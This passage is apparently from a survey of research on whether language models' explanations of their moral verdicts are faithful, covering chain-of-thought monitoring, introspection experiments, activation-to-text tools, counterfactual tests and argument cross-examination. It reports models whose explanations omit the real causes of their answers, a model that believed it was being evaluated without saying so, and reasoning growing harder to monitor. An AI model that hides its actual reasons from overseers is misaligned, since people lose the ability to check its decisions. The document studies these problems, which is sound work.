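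A tailored explanation can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a hospital manager's emails show that she is a utilitarian, and the model advises her to close a small clinic because the money would save more lives elsewhere. The argument about lives may have led the model to its advice, while the emails led it to use that argument instead of one about the clinic's promises to its patients. Claim 2 would then be true of the stated reason, but a reader could not tell from the explanation that a different manager might have received the opposite advice, defended just as sincerely in appearance.

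### When a model has to write its reasoning down

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Young reports that Baker and colleagues defended chains of thought (CoT) as highly informative for monitoring, even if they don't exactly match the model's internal computation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with the same point in its title, "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'".

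The reply is most convincing for difficult tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, so its text doesn't have to mention the hint. But if a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. Anyone monitoring the model can also read these results, and the model would fail without them.

Most test dilemmas aren't difficult in this sense. A model can answer the question about Heinz, for example, in one word. But few models could reliably divide a scarce drug among 40 patients under rules about urgency, waiting time and consent without writing anything. Their text would probably show how they applied the rules, but it might not show why they gave urgency more weight than waiting time, because that choice takes no calculation.

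Researchers can test whether a model needs written reasoning to judge a dilemma by making it answer immediately. If its verdict stays the same, the written reasoning isn't necessary, although the model might still use it when allowed to write it.

As models improve, they may also stop needing written reasoning for tasks that once required it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers therefore have to recheck the defense of written reasoning for each new model.

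### Asking models about preferences that researchers trained into them

A planted cue shows whether a model mentions one influence. To test whether it can describe how it weighs several considerations, researchers need to know how much weight it actually gives each one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to give each consideration a known weight.

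The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight from -100 to +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

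After training, Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate how heavily each model actually weighed each attribute. These estimates were close to the intended weights (correlations of .84 and .87). In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Because the conversations were separate, the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

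Plunkett and colleagues also trained each model on correct reports for half the characters and tested its reports on the other half. Finally, they asked about new characters whose preferences they had not trained the models on, so the models relied on their own assumptions about what such a person would like. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

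| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained-in weights | .10 | -.01 |
| Trained model | .54 | .50 |
| Trained model, after practice | .74 | .75 |
| Trained model, new characters | .46 | .40 |
| Trained model, new characters, after practice | .71 | .70 |

The original models in the first row serve the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers. They had the same general knowledge as the trained models but not the trained-in preferences, and their guesses were almost uninformative. So the trained models had information about their own choices that general knowledge couldn't supply. After practice, the trained models' accuracy approached the .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

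The figures for new characters are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model that assumes most people like high ceilings will probably choose homes accordingly, and an outside observer with the same assumption could predict how much weight it gives them. The models may have learned through practice to turn common sense into numbers more accurately.

Even the models' reports of trained-in weights don't show that they introspected, because, as Plunkett and colleagues point out, training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way. A correlation of .54 also leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a report about any one attribute could easily be wrong.

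These results justify some optimism about whether models can report their moral reasons. A model can have accurate information about how it weighs considerations, even if nobody has put that information into words. This makes it harder to dismiss every explanation from a model as invention. But the experiment, like Morris and colleagues', supplied the list of attributes, so it can't show whether a model would detect other influences, such as the tone of a story. It also measured general weights, which don't show what decided a particular case.

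The biggest difference is that post-training has taught GPT-4o a great deal about what to say when lives are at stake, but nobody had taught it which answers about ceiling height sound respectable. Researchers could repeat the experiment with moral choices and train the model to have a preference that sounds bad, such as giving scarce organs to wealthier patients. If the model reported that preference as accurately as it reported Macbeth's condo preferences, its moral self-reports would deserve more trust. If it said it looked only at medical need, we would know its explanation was false.

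### Evidence from inside the model

Between reading a question and producing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses these methods to test whether models can report on their own internal states.

He found the activations for a concept such as "all caps" by recording a model's activations on text in capital letters and on similar text without them, then taking the difference. He told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In successful cases, they reported the injection before they had written anything from which they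 could have inferred it.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
3. The information reaches the report internally, not through the model reading its own output.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't merely blurt out a word that the state makes likely.

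The second condition is the most useful for moral explanations. A model is correct when it calls itself a language model, but it may have learned to say this without examining anything. Similarly, a model that correctly says it cares about human life might be repeating what its training text says about models like it. Lindsey's experiments show that some reports meet the second condition, but he has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

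Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the reversed answers in Hall and colleagues' survey. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also added the activations for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking its earlier activations to decide whether an answer was its own, not just inventing a defense for whatever appeared in the conversation. Someone who alters those activations can therefore make the model claim an answer it never chose.

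Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed, that injection is an unnatural situation for a model, and that even correct reports may contain embellishments. Detecting the concept "bread" is also much simpler than identifying why one consideration outweighed another.

Other tools translate a model's activations into text instead of relying on the model's own report. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The same method could be used on the Heinz dilemma to look for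 signs that a model had reached a verdict before writing any reasons.

The translation may still be wrong, because nothing in the training directly rewards truth. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can pick out the right activation while misdescribing what it does. Similarly, "the 1920s house with the red door" may lead you to the right house even if it was built in 1950. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a version of the method whose descriptions picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simpler classifiers were better at identifying the kind of activation.

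In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training went on, descriptions of a model's activations became more useful for predicting its behavior but also contained more unsupported details. Both Chen and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) propose training methods to make the descriptions more reliable. For now, such a description is a second explanation that needs checking, although it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

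No one can yet fully determine what causes a model's verdict about Heinz. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work with earlier benefits. Tools that turn activations into text are among the more promising results. Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

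Even so, researchers can run experiments on a model that Kohlberg and Rest could not run on people. They can ask it about Heinz, then ask again with no memory of the first answer and one sentence of its reasoning replaced. They can give it a known set of moral weights and check which items it ranks highest. They can also remove a stated reason from the model's computation, which should change the verdict if the verdict depends on that reason. The main obstacle is access, since most of these experiments require a copy of the model that outside researchers can inspect and alter.

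### When a cause is not a moral reason

Even if researchers use such an experiment to find what produced a verdict, they still have to show that it was a moral reason. A headache may cause a judge to pass a harsh sentence, but it doesn't count in favor of the sentence.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a cause of a model's errors that looks more like a reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the errors to harm-related activity in the model, which interacted with refusal-related activity and kept the model from attending to the correct option. Weakening a single refusal-related feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

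Changing the activity that the researchers associate with harm changed the model's answers, which is good evidence that the activity caused them. It doesn't show that the model withheld information because someone might get hurt, since the activity could be a response to threatening words, whatever the user intends. If a nurse who asked how to prevent a poisoning also received wrong answers, danger to a person wouldn't explain them.

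The same doubt would arise if researchers found that activity associated with "life" made a model tell Heinz to steal the drug. That activity might represent what the wife stands to lose, or it might reflect how often people write about life and death when discussing this story. An experiment on the Heinz dilemma alone can't separate these possibilities, however precisely it locates the cause. To show that the activity represents the stakes, researchers would also have to find that it appears when a life is at stake but nobody mentions it, and that it doesn't push the model toward the same verdict when a story is full of talk about life but nobody is in danger.

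## Changing the case and questioning the reasons

Researchers can test a model's reasons without looking inside it. One way is a counterfactual test, which changes a detail of the case. If consent is the deciding reason in the model's explanation, researchers remove the consent, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdict changes. They can also raise objections to the model's reasons, without changing the case, and judge how well it replies.

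### A worked example

Suppose a nurse tells a patient's brother about the patient's diagnosis. The patient has agreed to this, and her brother will look after her at home. He happens to be a surgeon, and the conversation is on a Monday. A researcher asks a model 100 times whether the nurse acted acceptably, then changes one detail and asks another 100 times.

A factor's effect is the change in the probability of the verdict when only that factor changes. The researcher compares each effect with how often the model's explanations mention the factor. The figures in this table are invented.

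| Change to the story | Model says "acceptable" | Effect | Explanations that mention the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | | |
| The patient has not agreed | 80% | 10 points | 95% |
| The brother won't be looking after her | 60% | 30 points | 60% |
| The brother is a plumber | 35% | 55 points | 5% |
| The conversation takes place on a Tuesday | 89% | 1 point | 0% |

The explanations nearly always cite consent, which has a small effect on the verdict, and hardly ever cite the brother's profession, which has the largest. Across the four factors, the size of a factor's effect and how often the explanations mention it correlate at -.25, so the explanations don't show which factors changed the verdict. This counts against claim 2, that the stated reasons brought about the verdict. It also counts against claim 3, that verdicts follow morally relevant considerations, because a surgeon has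 no special right to know his sister's diagnosis. If the explanations had cited his profession, that would have supported claim 2 but not claim 3.

Tests that insert a cue show only whether a model's explanation mentions one outside influence, whereas this test covers the considerations in the story itself. But it can miss a real reason when another is enough on its own. If consent and the brother's role as carer are each enough for the model to approve, removing only one will leave the verdict unchanged, and the researcher has to remove both to see that they mattered.

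The wording of the change matters too. Deleting the sentence about the patient's agreement is different from saying that she has not agreed, because without that sentence a model might assume that the nurse had asked her. Also, with 100 answers to each version, a difference of 10 points could just about be due to chance.

### Comparing explanations with effects at scale

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) automated this comparison. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

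For the main experiments, GPT-4o listed the factors in each question and wrote new versions with one factor removed or replaced. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version from three models, and GPT-4o noted which factors the explanations presented as influential. The researchers calculated each factor's effect using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution of answers changes. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the factors' effects and how often the model's explanations cite those factors.

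| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .75 | .50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .62 | .30 |
| GPT-4o | .56 | .34 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so it is very uncertain. GPT-4o's score for social bias, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from .24 to .86. The oldest model's lead may therefore be due to chance.

The individual cases are more informative. In one, a rich man is checking the oven for a bake sale while a low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the models were asked which man is incompetent. All three almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth. Yet wealth had a large effect on its answer (0.64), while what the men were doing had almost none (0.03). When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o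 often chose the man who had asked for help.

GPT-4o apparently declined to choose because the question mentioned wealth, but it said its reason was that the men's actions were ambiguous. Most people would approve of its answer and find the explanation sensible. Only the changed version shows that the explanation left out the main reason for the answer.

Neither set of questions consisted of moral dilemmas, and this measure of effect would need changing for such dilemmas because it doesn't show which way a verdict moved. The patient's consent would count as influential under the divergence whether removing it made a model more or less willing to approve of the nurse. Measuring the change in the probability of a particular verdict would show the direction.

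### Changes that shouldn't matter

Claim 3 also requires a verdict to stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this by repeating an experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had found that most models' preferences resembled people's. Oh and Demberg changed only how the prompt presented the two options. The table shows how often this changed a model's choice.

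| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The options swap labels but keep their places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The options swap places but the labels don't | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The instruction to answer in one word becomes a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

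A model that chose at random would change its answer about half the time. These four models, all now old, also selected their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. The largest model was the most consistent overall, but it still changed more than a third of its choices when the options swapped labels.

Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the original stories. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in about three quarters of the stories where the options differed in the number of people, and spared pets rather than humans in about three quarters of those where they differed in species. A model that simply favored Case 1 would therefore have seemed to prefer saving larger groups and to value pets over humans. Researchers can avoid this by presenting every option equally often in each position.

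People are sensitive to wording too, so Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, starting with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question asked about the opposite action. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases while the version without chatbot training showed neither, which suggests that this training produced them in that model.

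The lean towards "no" may come more from the answer format than from the model's view of the case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates several sources of this bias by independently varying the question, the labels and the printed order. On a scale from -1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of -0.91, of which -0.70 was due to the word "no" and -0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased (-0.08), but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever course of action that verdict supported.

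The same models' free-text decisions largely agreed with their ratings on numerical scales (a median correlation of .87). Their views therefore seem steadier than their yes-or-no answers suggest.

### Is a preference for inaction a mistake?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with 218 pairs of stories. In one story, a friend is waiting for your instruction to put down a badly injured deer. In the paired story, the friend will put the deer down unless you stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first story and lets it die in the second.

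The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often made the opposite error, choosing to act in both stories in 23 percent of pairs. Lee and colleagues had selected stories that divided AI personas representing different moral theories. On randomly chosen stories, the average omission bias was a little over half as high.

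A preference for inaction may be morally relevant, unlike a bias towards the word "no". Someone may believe she has no business deciding the deer's fate, and so refuse either to order its death or to prevent it. Many people think causing harm by acting is worse than allowing it, as the participants in Cushman, Young and Hauser's experiments did. Researchers can count this pattern against claim 3 only if they assume that the difference between acting and not acting doesn't matter morally in these stories.

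### Unrelated emotions

The mood of irrelevant text can also influence a verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, unrelated narratives before moral questions. The narratives were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). Some questions were clear-cut, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

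The largest effect was in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. In the clear-cut cases, unpleasant narratives lowered the probability that it would choose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral narratives also lowered it. Across all the models, the largest difference between unpleasant and neutral narratives was somewhat over 10 points, so much of Llama's drop probably came from adding any narrative at all, rather than from its emotional content.

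GPT-4.1 was much steadier, and the narratives did not significantly change its judgments of other people's conduct. Letting models reason first reduced the effect in the clear-cut cases but didn't remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that adding emotions to a situation reversed up to 20 percent of models' verdicts, and that more capable models were less susceptible.

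One chain of thought suggests how this can happen. After a narrative about a messy roommate, Qwen3 4B wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered how that mood might affect the decision. The model seems to have been predicting what an irritated person would do rather than working out what the person should do. Disgust, at least, seems to have little or no such effect on people's moral judgments, so the models may have learned a common belief about how moods affect judgment and followed it more closely than people do.

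### Changes that should matter

A model that always gave the same verdict would pass every test that changed only irrelevant details, so researchers also need to make changes that ought to affect the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the effects of adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships to simple cases. Most additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Details about consequences had the largest effect on average.

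Models responded more clearly when Libert and colleagues raised the stakes in their simulated jobs. In 22 of 27 combinations of model and job, the verdicts either moved fairly consistently in one direction as the stakes rose or barely moved. In one job, a model had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had previously declined one because of her budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs when it cost a small fee, and in 2 percent when it cost half her monthly pension.

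Claim 3 predicts this. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the model whose verdicts shifted by 99 points when only the wording changed. A model's verdicts can depend strongly on what matters in one situation and on phrasing in another, so evidence for claim 3 from one kind of case doesn't necessarily apply to others.

### Do models rank moral values?

A model that weighs values against each other should also be consistent across comparisons. Suppose it judges that wounding civilians is worse than destroying an ally's tank, and that destroying the tank is worse than destroying a temple. It should then judge that wounding civilians is worse than destroying the temple. This property is called transitivity. If the model reverses the last judgment, it can't have reached all three by applying a single ranking, even if its justification for each one sounds good.

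In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity. They used one-sentence stories in which someone violates one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The model had to choose which of two violations was worse. They presented each of the 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they didn't have to repeat the questions.

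| Result | Sets of choices |
|---|---|
| The choices fit one ranking, with at least 50% probability on the favored side of every pair | 36 of 60 |
| The choices fit one ranking, with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Reversing the printed order changed the ranking or where it broke down | 26 of 30 pairs of sets |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight decisive sets. If a model had chosen at random in each pair, only about one set in 400 would have fitted a ranking, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. But these rankings need not come from moral values. If the tester arranges the principles in a list and always prints the higher one first, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and the opposite ranking when the tester reverses the order. Grok came close to this at one level of severity, where reversing the order moved physical harm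 from the worst violation to the second least serious.

Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least serious, much like most people's. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. A researcher who saw only the averages might credit a model with a hierarchy of values that it did not follow in any one set of choices.

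Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because they needed the answer in the first token. Their results therefore apply to immediate verdicts, and a model that reasons first might be more consistent. Even perfect transitivity would not show that a ranking was moral, since a model that always chose the longer sentence would also produce a transitive ranking.

### Cross-examining an argument

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, questioned the models' arguments instead of changing the cases. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas without a clearly preferable answer and let the models reply in their own words. The procedure has four steps:

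1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before it from the justification that came after, and put each through the remaining steps.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main type of argument, usually from 13 patterns that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues described. Most patterns come with a set of critical questions, which Claude rewrites to fit the dilemma.
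3. The model that gave the verdict answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score this defense. They judge whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant and whether they give enough support for the conclusion.

Suppose a model answers that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife will die without it. This is an argument from consequences, so the model might be asked how likely the drug is to save her and whether the theft could have worse consequences. If it instead argues that a husband must keep his vows, it might be asked whether that rule allows exceptions. The questions depend on the model's argument, so it can do well whichever moral outlook it argues from.

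With nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges, there could have been 7,200 sets of scores (called "cells"). Of these, 400 were missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning was available only in encrypted form, and another 22 were missing because of refusals and formatting errors, which left 6,778. In the table, a failure means that a judge gave the lowest score on at least one criterion.

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Cells with a failure | Dilemmas where the type of argument changed |
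|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 42.0% |

The models nearly always gave relevant answers. When they failed, it was usually because their claims gave too little support for the conclusion. Weak defenses were about as long as strong ones but used more words such as "might" and "perhaps". A judge found a contradiction or an abandoned argument in only about 2 percent of cells.

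Claude may therefore fail so often partly because it readily qualifies its claims when questioned, as a fair-minded person often does after hearing a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

### Reasoning compared with justification

In all eight models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning before the verdict was better defended than the justification after it. The differences in the average score for individual answers were small, between 0.008 and 0.032. They are still surprising, because we might expect the justification to be more polished, since it is written for the user.

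The procedure may have produced some of the difference. A model could see both its reasoning and its justification when defending the reasoning, but usually only the justification when defending the justification. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "reasoning" was the provider's summary, which may not match what the model wrote.

The type of argument changed between reasoning and justification in at least 20 percent of dilemmas for each of the eight models. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8 percent of the reasoning texts to about 16 percent of the justifications. Samway and colleagues also found that models cited outcomes more when they explained a verdict they had already given. Someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often these models reasoned from consequences.

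Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the classifying, so some of the changes may be inconsistencies in its labels. But some of the agreement between the two texts would also be expected by chance. About 70 percent of all the arguments were of one type, in which an action is right because it serves a value, and labels assigned independently in these proportions would match about half the time.

Both judges were also among the tested models. GPT-5.4 helped to assign its own average score, which was the highest. Claude doesn't seem to have favored itself, since its defenses failed most often, and GPT-5.4 failed them for insufficient support about as often as Claude did. The judges agreed on whether a defense had any failure for 89.6 percent of defenses, and a human settled the rest. Two judges who failed defenses at similar rates would have agreed about 70 percent of the time by chance, because most defenses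 passed.

### What passing would show

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results count against the strong version of the facsimile problem, in which a model that only matches surface patterns would be unable to defend the steps of its argument when challenged. The results show that these models can do more than recite an opening argument. But a skilled advocate can defend a reason she invented for the occasion, even under cross-examination. Hall and colleagues secretly reversed Swedish participants' answers, and many of those participants then argued sincerely for opinions they hadn't given.

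Researchers could measure how much of a model's score reflects skill at advocacy by assigning it the opposite verdict and asking it the same questions, much as Lind's test includes arguments for both sides. If the model defended the assigned verdict as well as its own, a good defense would be weak evidence of what had led to the original verdict. If it did much worse, that would be some evidence that its stated reasons were connected to its original verdict, though the assigned verdict might be harder to defend.

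Libert and colleagues tested the same nine models, so the models that could defend their verdicts when questioned were also the ones whose verdicts shifted when the wording changed. Arguing for a verdict is therefore a different ability from reaching it consistently.

Conversely, suppose a model's verdicts respond to consent in hundreds of varied stories about medicine, money and friendship, and stay the same when researchers change the labels, the order or the weather. That would support claim 3 for consent even if the model's explanations never mentioned consent. A hospital that wants to know how the model will treat its next patient would learn more from this pattern than from an eloquent defense of one verdict. The hospital would still have to decide for itself which considerations are relevant, as the story of the deer shows.

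Researchers could also combine questioning with changes to the case. If a model says that the nurse acted acceptably because the patient consented, they could ask what it would have said if the patient had not consented, then check that prediction by giving it the changed case in a new conversation. A model that invents reasons might sometimes predict correctly, but it would have difficulty doing so across many cases unless its explanations contained real information about how it decides.
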